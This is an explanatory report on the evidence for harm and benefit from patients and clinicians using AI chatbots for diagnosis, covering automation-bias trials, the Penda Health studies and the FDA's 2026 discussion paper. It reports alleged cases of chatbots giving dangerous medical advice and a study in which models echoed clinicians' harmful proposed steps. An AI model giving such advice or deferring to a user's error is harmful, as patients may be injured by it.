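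These are one side's claims, and news reports of a complaint do not prove them. Chat records could show what ChatGPT wrote, which would make the evidence stronger than in the bromide case. It would be harder to prove that what it wrote caused the harm. Winters would have to show that he would otherwise have gone to hospital sooner and that earlier treatment would have reduced the harm. In the epilepsy case, reducing a seizure medicine is known to be dangerous, so it is medically plausible that the alleged advice led to the death. But people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine as prescribed, so the court would need to know how the woman died and what dose she was taking at the time.

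ECRI, an independent US patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026 in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. RISE Health's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards* gives ECRI's main reasons as rapid adoption, the lack of regulation, and growing evidence that chatbots can produce unsafe advice. These reasons don't include a count of injured patients, so the ranking is an expert judgment about risk.

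ECRI's warning also covers more than unsupervised use by patients. In one of its examples, a chatbot gave wrong advice on a matter for hospital staff, approving an electrode placement that could have burned the patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*. ECRI tested only general chatbots, not health products such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI advises users to check a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source, but someone without a doctor may not have one.

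### Evidence of benefit

News outlets have reported correct diagnoses as well as injuries. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 article in the Independent about how ChatGPT identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. This case provides about as much evidence as the bromide case. It shows that the outcome is possible, but journalists do not write about people who got a wrong diagnosis and ignored it, or who got a right one that their doctor would have reached the same week.

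The triage tests provide better evidence of benefit, although the papers reporting them emphasise the failures. ChatGPT Health sent every patient with a stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or a torn aorta to the emergency department. When two levels of urgency were acceptable, 96% of its answers gave one of them. Someone who would otherwise have tried to sleep off a stroke could benefit greatly from being told to go to the emergency department.

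A chatbot may also do better than an official symptom checker. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the NHS's online symptom checker on ten invented cases. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS checker under-triaged one. The NHS checker classified every non-emergency correctly, but the chatbots sometimes recommended emergency assessment for a kidney infection that did not need it. With only five emergencies in the test, even a chatbot that misses 45% of all emergencies would have a 5% chance of recognising all five.

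Evidence about what patients go on to do is rarer. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on an AI platform for checking symptoms, which looked at the care patients sought as well as the care they had intended to seek. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. This is the most direct evidence that a tool used alone can improve decisions about care, but the platform was built only for checking symptoms, and general chatbots may not have the same effect.

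Patients may also arrive at an appointment better informed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes earlier research in which users said AI helped them understand their symptoms and possible causes. Web searches can highlight rare and frightening diseases, while a conversation with AI lets people ask follow-up questions. However, people who feel informed can still be wrong, and the Oxford participants who used chatbots named fewer relevant conditions than those who mostly searched the web.

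Randomised trials could separate how patients feel about using AI from the results they get, but some trials test something other than patients using AI alone. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot for patients moving from a primary care doctor to a specialist. These patients already have access to doctors, so a benefit to them would not show that a chatbot helps someone deciding whether to see a doctor.

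### Why the rate of harm is unknown

Nobody can calculate how often chatbots harm patients, because there is no count of the injuries or of the uses. US rules require the makers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but companies that treat their chatbots as ordinary software have no such duty. An injury becomes public only if a doctor asks about chatbots and writes up the case, or if a family finds the conversation and sues. Slow harms are especially easy to miss. If a chatbot tells a woman that her mole looks harmless and a dermatologist finds a melanoma a year later, probably nobody will connect the two.

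*CARE-Bench* cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved someone's own symptoms or a discussion of a condition. It is not known how many of those people were seriously ill. The analysis is a better guide to what people ask about than OpenAI's figures for overall use, such as the more than 40 million people a day that RISE Health cites, which do not separate a question about vitamins from one about chest pain.

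Records of real use generally end when the user leaves the tool. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations*, for example, draws on 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a free public symptom checker. The records include the tool's advice and what users said they would do next, but not whether they did it or what a doctor found.

Most other studies stop even earlier, after assessing the chatbot's answer. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* discusses an experiment in which researchers typed incomplete descriptions into ChatGPT-4.0, as a patient might. Experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of the 94 answers correct. The experiment did not measure how many people such answers would mislead. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, reports that people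 say they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a doctor's. If they behave that way, wrong answers do less harm than one would expect from the error rate alone, but correct answers also help less.

Even a complete count of injuries would leave out what people would have done without a chatbot. Suppose that 10,000 people with an emergency ask a chatbot for advice, and that it wrongly tells 10% of them to wait. Suppose also that half of the people whose own plan conflicts with the advice change their minds. The result then depends on how many would have stayed at home anyway:

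| | 20% would have stayed at home | 5% would have stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| People who go to hospital because of the chatbot | 900 | 225 |
| People who stay at home because of the chatbot | 400 | 475 |
| Net change in people who go | 500 more | 250 fewer |

In this example the chatbot wrongly advises people to stay at home 10% of the time, so it does more good than harm if they would make that mistake more often on their own. The Oxford participants tended to underestimate urgency with or without a chatbot, so the error rate without one could well be above 10%. But they also ignored or lost much of the correct advice, which would shrink the gains. In either column, the people the chatbot kept at home could appear in case reports and lawsuits, but there would probably be no record of those it sent to hospital in time.

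## Whether a clinician between tool and patient reduces harm

The case for keeping patients away from diagnostic AI in severe situations rests on four premises:

1. Errors in severe situations do more damage than other errors, and the damage is harder to reverse.
2. Clinicians catch errors that patients would miss.
3. Clinicians see the output in time to prevent harm.
4. Patients who cannot use the tool would otherwise get adequate care.

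If all four premises hold, clinician-only access should reduce harm. Supervised patient use does not depend on the premise about other care, because the patient still has the tool.

### What severity adds

The premise that wrong answers do more harm in severe situations follows almost directly from the IMDRF's definition of a critical situation. But withholding a correct answer also does more harm in those situations.

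In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. An updated version of the study scores 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that draw on medical literature. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

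Omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test, made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The true rates may be lower, because the scoring often counted an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. Even the worst system did better than doing nothing, but the cases were mostly low-urgency problems, and few people with worrying symptoms do nothing forever. Severity raises the stakes of both using a tool and refusing it, so it doesn't show which is safer.

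### Physicians given wrong advice

Early experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors were discouraging. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the study measured how readers respond to bad advice rather than how a real product performs.

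Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians.

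Physicians given AI advice with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The gap was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores in the three clean cases, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

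However, the trial had no group without AI. Correct advice probably helped the control group, so a physician who ignored every planted error could still have scored lower. Automation bias therefore explains some of the 14 points, but perhaps not all.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to reduce the bias. The 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The physicians seem to have caught more errors when other software flagged possible ones. Patients could be shown the same traffic light, but the trial did not test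 whether it would help them.

### How many errors a physician corrects

A study with an AI that made its own mistakes allows a more exact estimate. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer and its sources from an AI assistant called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to work out what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong:

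| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

The physicians reached the right answer about a third of the time when CORA was wrong, and gave a wrong answer about a tenth of the time when it was right, mostly because they stuck to an initial mistake. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, better than the physicians who used it.

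These rates give a rough test of when a physician's review helps. Let *e* be the share of AI answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the physician corrects, and *s* the share of right AI answers that the physician replaces with a wrong one. Review reduces the number of errors if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

With *c* at 34% and *s* at 10%, review would help only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time. CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time. The values of *c* and *s* would differ for other physicians and other software, so the threshold is only an illustration.

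The test also weights every error equally, regardless of severity. The physicians added about twice as many errors as they removed (67 against 31). Their review would still have reduced harm overall if the errors they removed were, on average, more than about twice as harmful as the ones they added. A dermatologist who catches a few melanomas that the mole classifier missed, but also orders some unnecessary biopsies, may well meet that condition.

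### Checking the basis for a recommendation

The US exclusion for clinical decision support is based on the assumption that a professional can check a recommendation by reviewing its basis. The CORA study suggests that this check can fail. When physicians started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Other kinds of explanation may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

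Specialists who can examine the evidence seem to do better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them. By the researchers' strict definition, adopting the wrong prediction harmed the pathologist's assessment in only 12 of those cases, or one in ten. A pathologist can check the AI's answer against the tissue, whereas a physician with a written case and a plausible citation has less to check it against. The AI also made few errors in that trial, so there was little opportunity for harm.

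Automation bias may also be weaker in ordinary practice. In the trial of a chatbot for patients moving from primary to specialist care, Tao and colleagues could not distinguish notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments from notes by doctors who had not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it does not show how they would have handled a wrong one.

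None of these trials gave clinicians and patients the same wrong advice, so the best available comparison is indirect. In the Oxford study, members of the public chose among a chatbot's suggestions only slightly better than chance. A physician who corrects a third of an AI's errors is an unreliable safeguard, but is probably still more reliable than most patients.

### Physicians with AI against AI alone

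Some researchers expect clinicians will soon make AI's advice worse. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who checks its work is likely to make the results worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they relied partly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. One explanation is that experts tend to override algorithms even after learning the algorithms are more accurate. Two co-authors have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

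The trials since 2024 support part of this argument. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did. Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases to test a customised version of GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the system then set out where they disagreed. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, against 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians using it. Better design can therefore close much of the gap between physicians and the AI, but physicians using the AI in this trial did not outperform the AI alone.

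In a larger trial with a newer model, Wu and colleagues had 101 US generalist physicians write plans for cases with and without access to GPT-5.4. Access improved the plans, but the physicians still scored lower than many AI systems alone. When they used the AI, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average and often left out its good recommendations. Adding all of these recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above the AI's, evidently because the physicians knew things the AI had missed.

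Ignoring good advice from AI may be as much of a problem as accepting bad advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists who were no more accurate on average with AI than without it, because they gave its output too little weight. *RareLens* (2026) found that physicians improved with help from a model for rare diseases but still did worse than the model alone.

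These comparisons are weaker evidence about patients than they appear. "AI alone" usually means an AI given a complete written case, which someone with medical training prepared by questioning and examining the patient. A person at home has to do that work herself, and the Oxford participants often did it badly. If software can do better without a physician's final check, that is a reason to reconsider the check, but it doesn't show that patients can manage without the physician who gathered the facts.

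The scoring can also favour software. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that nine primary care physicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after they read AI advice. But it notes that guideline checklists penalise omissions more than unnecessary tests, so a model can score well by listing everything. A physician may lose points for leaving out a test the patient does not need.

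### When the AI copies the clinician

A check is most useful when the two opinions are independent, and a clinician can make the AI's opinion less independent by giving it her own first. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician gave them to the AI first, and 3% of the time when the AI answered first.

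In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a clinician's mistakes affect AI recommendations. They gave 61 published cases to eight models in 21 configurations, together with a clinician's analysis that omitted the correct diagnosis and proposed some harmful next steps. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the steps that experts had judged potentially fatal, compared with 11% for the most careful version of Gemini 3 Pro.

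Newer models may be less swayed by a clinician's mistaken opinion, and telling a model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way. But if a dermatologist wrongly types "probably benign" before she runs the mole classifier's chatbot, it could repeat her mistake as if it were a second opinion.

### The Penda Health clinics

Most of these experiments used written cases. The largest study of real visits took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship see most patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. It reviews the clinical officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, a window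 opens and the officer must acknowledge it, but can then keep the original plan.

The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These levels are uncertain because the reviewers agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-authored it.

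Patients in the AI group did not clearly recover better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial in the same network. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but not significantly. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Clinicians with the tool again recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans.

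The case for restricting access to clinicians depends on the clinician checking the software, but at Penda the software checks the clinician. The results are a good reason to give AI to clinicians, but they do not show that clinicians correct AI, or what would happen if patients used the tool themselves.

One part of the trial tested how well clinicians judged the AI's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Only 82 alerts contained advice that was neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified choices concerned sound advice, which the clinicians had presumably ignored or followed only in part.

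### Whether the clinician sees the output in time

A warning can reach a clinician too late to be useful. Penda first ran its check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. Penda moved the check earlier and cut the average response time to under three seconds, but clinicians with the tool at first still left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. That was about the same as the share of visits in which the tool would have raised a red alert when nobody could see its alerts. The rate fell to 20% after Penda improved the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. A company that only sends its output to a clinician should not expect the same result.

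Reviewing also takes effort. Vedadi and colleagues suspected that the long notes from their guardrailed version of AMIE increased the mental load on the physicians approving them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias about 7% of the time. A time limit did not change how often this happened but seemed to make the resulting errors larger, although the study had few such cases. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that the usual reliance on human review assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true.

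Waiting for a clinician can prolong an illness. Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2023 randomised trial in which some people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. These patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it in the usual way. UpDoc avoids this delay because nobody has to approve each dose.

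In an emergency, waiting for a clinician to review an app's advice could be fatal. Suppose that 100 people who are having a heart attack consult an app, which correctly tells 90 of them to call an ambulance and wrongly tells 10 to wait. Suppose a clinician reviews every answer before the patient sees it, which takes an hour, and corrects a third of the errors. About three more people are then told to call an ambulance, but they and the 90 whom the app advised correctly all get that advice an hour late.

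The service could avoid most of this problem by sending "call an ambulance" warnings immediately and holding only reassuring answers for review. More people would go to hospital unnecessarily, but nobody would wait for a correct warning. The ten people the app wrongly reassured would need some instruction for the hour before the review, such as to call an ambulance if the pain continued.

The FDA's reason for keeping time-critical software within device law also applies here. Urgency makes errors dangerous and a clinician's review less dependable. Review is more dependable when a condition is severe but not urgent. A patient who needs to choose a cancer treatment this month has time for an oncologist to examine the software's reasoning, and probably for a second oncologist to do so as well.

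### Care without the tool

Restricting a diagnostic tool to clinicians protects patients only if they have something better to turn to. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, while the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9. A rule that reserves a tool for physicians would therefore limit access far more in sub-Saharan Africa, and at Penda it would exclude even the clinical officers who provide most of the care.

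Reaching a clinician does not guarantee adequate care either. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. The problem is smaller in richer countries but persists. In the study of guideline adherence, the nine primary care physicians followed only 30.2% of the recommendations for specialist cases without AI. Measured against those recommendations, a patient who cannot see a specialist may get fairly incomplete advice from the doctor who is available.

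Patients who are denied a specialised tool can also ask a general chatbot. The KFF poll mentioned earlier suggests that many people use AI to decide whether to see a provider at all, so denying them one product would probably not stop them and could leave them using a worse one. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the four clinical tools made fewer severe errors than the general models. This gap might be smaller for patients, because the cases were doctors' questions and the tools write their answers for doctors.

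A tool for patients also has a drawback, since some people would use it instead of a doctor they could have seen. Whether access does more good than harm depends on what people would do without the tool. In an invented example, 1,000 people have the same worrying symptom, and the tool would lead to harm for 10% of those who used it, or 100 people if everyone did.

| Without the tool | Chance of harm | Where doctors are easy to see | Where doctors are hard to see |
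|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor soon | 4% | 800 people, 32 harmed | 300 people, 12 harmed |
| Ask a general chatbot | 16% | 150 people, 24 harmed | 400 people, 64 harmed |
| Do nothing | 30% | 50 people, 15 harmed | 300 people, 90 harmed |
| Total harmed | | 71 | 166 |

For the same software and symptom, refusing patients the tool prevents harm to 29 people where doctors are easy to see but harms 66 more people where doctors are hard to see. Long waits have a similar effect to a shortage of doctors, because someone whose appointment is six months away is in one of the two lower rows until then.

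A regulator might argue that it should improve access to doctors instead of approving a mediocre substitute, which is reasonable if the doctors are coming soon. It might also fear that an approved app would attract people who could easily see a doctor, which is a real risk if the app looks authoritative. Supervised patient use could help both where doctors are scarce and where they are easy to see if there were enough clinicians to supervise, but patients usually turn to software because clinicians are in short supply.

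### Where the case for restriction holds

The table applies the last three premises to situations that are all severe or potentially so.

| Situation | Can a clinician catch the error? | In time? | Is there adequate care without the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspicious mole, with a dermatologist available within weeks | Often, by examining the mole | Yes | Yes |
| The same mole, with no dermatologist for a year | Often, once someone examines it | Perhaps not | No |
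| Chest pain at home | Less reliably from a typed description | Often not | Only if the person calls for help |
| Choosing a chemotherapy drug | Often, if the oncologist reads beyond the citations | Yes | Yes, from the oncologist |
| Adjusting insulin at home | Mainly by setting limits in advance | Not for every dose | Often, but slowly |

Clinician-only access is easiest to defend for the chemotherapy drug. The oncologist has the training and time to disagree with the software, and the patient loses little because she would need a prescription for the drug anyway. A heart attack is at least as dangerous, but clinician-only access is hardest to defend for chest pain because the patient may not have time to wait for approval. For the mole, the answer depends on how long the patient would wait to see a dermatologist, which is unrelated to how dangerous melanoma is.

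Severity alone is a poor basis for deciding who may use a diagnostic tool. It is a good reason to require some safeguard. A clinician is a good safeguard when she has independent evidence, enough time and a realistic chance of reaching the patient. If she has none of these, requiring her approval adds little protection and may keep a correct warning from someone who needs it.

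## Proposals to grade access by independence, consequence and tested competence

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. In it, the agency considers judging each function of a device by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. It also considers testing these devices somewhat as the medical profession tests doctors. Both ideas would affect how much evidence a maker needs before offering a device to patients, though neither would directly determine who may use one.

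The paper is not guidance and has no legal force. The FDA wrote on the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it was not proposing any policy change or telling companies what evidence to submit. The agency asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA wants the exercise to inform future guidance.

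That guidance could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later. In the meantime it made policy case by case. For example, it accepted the first advance plans for software changes in 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them.

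### The two axes

The *activity axis* has four positions, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary:

1. Non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Action under a health professional's supervision.
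4. Fully autonomous action.

Actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders. The *consequences axis* runs from limited to severe harm, and risk rises along both axes. The table shows the FDA's examples as described in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review.

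| | Milder consequences of an error | Graver consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives advice | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Software acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

The examples are easy to rank within a row or a column, but not diagonally. Prescribing for strep throat is more independent than advising someone with chest pain, but the wrong advice could be fatal. Covington points out that the FDA has not specified how much testing each region of the grid would require, or how the regions correspond to classes I, II and III.

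Suppose the mole classifier ran on a generative model. A public version that displayed "this is melanoma" would assign a diagnosis, so it could count as fully autonomous. A version that displayed "see a dermatologist this week" would be action-directing. The FDA's axis separates diagnoses made with a doctor's oversight from those made without it, whereas the IMDRF's grid puts both in the same column.

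However, the FDA's axis makes that separation only for software that acts. An app that advises patients on their insulin dose could have the same position on the axis whether a clinician had set its limits, as with UpDoc, or nobody had. When a patient is alone, software that directs an action may differ little in practice from software that takes it, because nobody else decides whether to follow the instruction.

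### Patients, generalists and measurements

The FDA asks whether functions for patients are riskier than those for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an output's reliability. According to Innolitics, functions for patients might rank higher on the consequences axis. The IMDRF's note on lay users works in much the same way.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a post on an FDA law blog, compares the grid of independence and consequence to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In Lenz's reading, more independent software has less oversight, so its errors are more likely to cause harm. A patient's difficulty in spotting an error also makes harm more likely but no more severe, since an untreated melanoma is equally dangerous whoever misread the result. That difficulty may therefore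 belong on the independence axis rather than the consequence axis.

The results would depend on which axis is adjusted when a patient can't judge the advice. Someone who can't judge advice about poison ivy may end up with the wrong cream and an itchy rash, so moving that advice towards "severe" on the consequences axis would exaggerate the danger. Advice about chest pain is already near the top of that axis, so the same adjustment would hardly change its position, even though the patient's inability to check the advice matters far more in that case.

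The FDA raises a similar question about generalists who use software in a specialist's field. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency links this question to the US decision-support exclusion, which also depends on whether the user can review the basis for a recommendation. A family doctor could therefore need a better-tested version of a tool than a dermatologist, as in the FDA's separate device types for skin lesions.

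Even a specialist may be unable to check some outputs. The FDA is considering placing measurements, signal processing and in vitro diagnostics higher on the consequences axis, even when they don't direct anyone to act. A doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's symptoms, but she can't tell from a blood glucose reading whether the software calculated it correctly.

### Wording, long conversations and false alarms

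The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" would not necessarily make it less directive. This would close a loophole left by participants in the MHRA's workshop, who were inclined to accept "you may have this disease" as information.

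Conversations are harder to classify because their content can shift. A user might ask what melanoma looks like, then describe her own mole, and finally ask whether she can wait until after her holiday. The chatbot's first answer is general information, but its last could delay cancer treatment. The FDA is considering assessing such software over realistic conversations instead of single replies. It has not decided whether to classify the whole function by the most directive reply in a conversation. If it did, almost any chatbot that discusses symptoms would count as action-directing.

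The agency also treats unnecessary alarm as a harm. Sending too many people to hospital can lead to needless care, take up staff time, cause anxiety and make users trust later warnings less. In the earlier example of 10,000 moles photographed by the public, an app that sent everyone to a dermatologist would catch the one melanoma that the classifier missed, but would also make 6,993 more unnecessary referrals. That app would score better on a test that counted only missed cancers.

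All of this applies only if the software is a medical device. According to Covington, the FDA acknowledges that many uses of generative AI in health care may fall outside its device oversight but does not specify which. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI says is not intended for diagnosis, could therefore remain outside the framework while a small company's app for the same symptoms was subject to it. Crowell & Moring advises companies that have classified their tools as unregulated to reconsider, particularly if the tools give patients health information, even when it is labeled as education.

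### Tests modelled on medical training

Device makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, the FDA wrote, the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Medical schools also cannot test a student on every patient she will meet, so they test a selection of skills, watch her practise under supervision and then expect her to handle cases she was never examined on.

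The FDA's *competency-based approach* would follow the same order, with benchmarks first, then *clinical confirmation*, then monitoring after release. *Benchmarks* are standard sets of test cases that a maker can run in large numbers without patients. The FDA proposes ten elements and would apply to each device only those that suit its use and risk. The table summarises Innolitics' description of the elements.

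| Group | Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Emergencies | Prompt escalation as a case develops, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Uncertainty | False confidence on disputed or outdated points |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
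| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, a full list of possible diagnoses |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clarity for people with different levels of health knowledge, coercive language, automation bias |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated questions, paraphrases, long conversations |
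| Generalisability | Groups of users | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy |
| Agents | Tasks with several steps | Safe planning, recognising failed tools, a human check before irreversible steps |

Several of these correspond to failures researchers have already measured, such as ChatGPT Health's trouble with emergencies that are still developing and the inconsistent answers Xiao and colleagues found. A benchmark covering emergencies and consistency could have exposed both problems before release.

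The maker would test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, rather than the underlying general model, because instructions, search tools and safety filters can change the model's output. The maker would also set the pass mark in advance, and the people grading the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The FDA is open to using another language model as the grader if it meets the same standard of independence.

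The FDA warns that a model may have seen public benchmark questions during training, that scores may cluster near the maximum, and that the questions may not represent real patients. It asks whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets. Shared tests would let reviewers compare products directly, which they cannot do if every company writes its own test. But companies would have a reason to train their models for a shared test, so its owner would have to keep many of the questions secret and replace them regularly.

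### Whether the tests would include the patient

Good benchmark results would be weak evidence of how patients use a product. In the Oxford study, the chatbots usually named a relevant condition when given the full scenario, which is all a benchmark would have tested, but most people who used the chatbots did not identify one.

Clinical confirmation is supposed to fill such gaps. The FDA lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last column of the table is an assessment of what each would reveal about a tool that patients use alone.

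| Approach | How it works | Would it show what patients do with the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software processes inputs from past patients | No |
| Shadow deployment | The software runs during real care, but its output does not affect it | No |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors present cases to the software | Only partly, because actors know their role |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the software's output in real cases | Not unless researchers also follow the patients |
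| Prospective study | Researchers follow people who use the software, sometimes in a randomised trial | Yes, if they record decisions and outcomes |

The FDA wrote that a prospective study might not be necessary for every device. Skipping one is reasonable for a program that drafts a note for a specialist, who will read it anyway. Skipping one is riskier for a patient's triage app, because the four less demanding approaches could all give good results even if users misunderstood the advice or left out the symptom that mattered.

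A maker could test lay use more cheaply by running the Oxford experiment with its own product. Payments to participants in that experiment totalled about £2,900, though designing and analysing it would have cost much more. Such a test would not show what happens to sick people, but it could stop a product whose users do no better than people with a search engine. The maker could repeat it after each major update.

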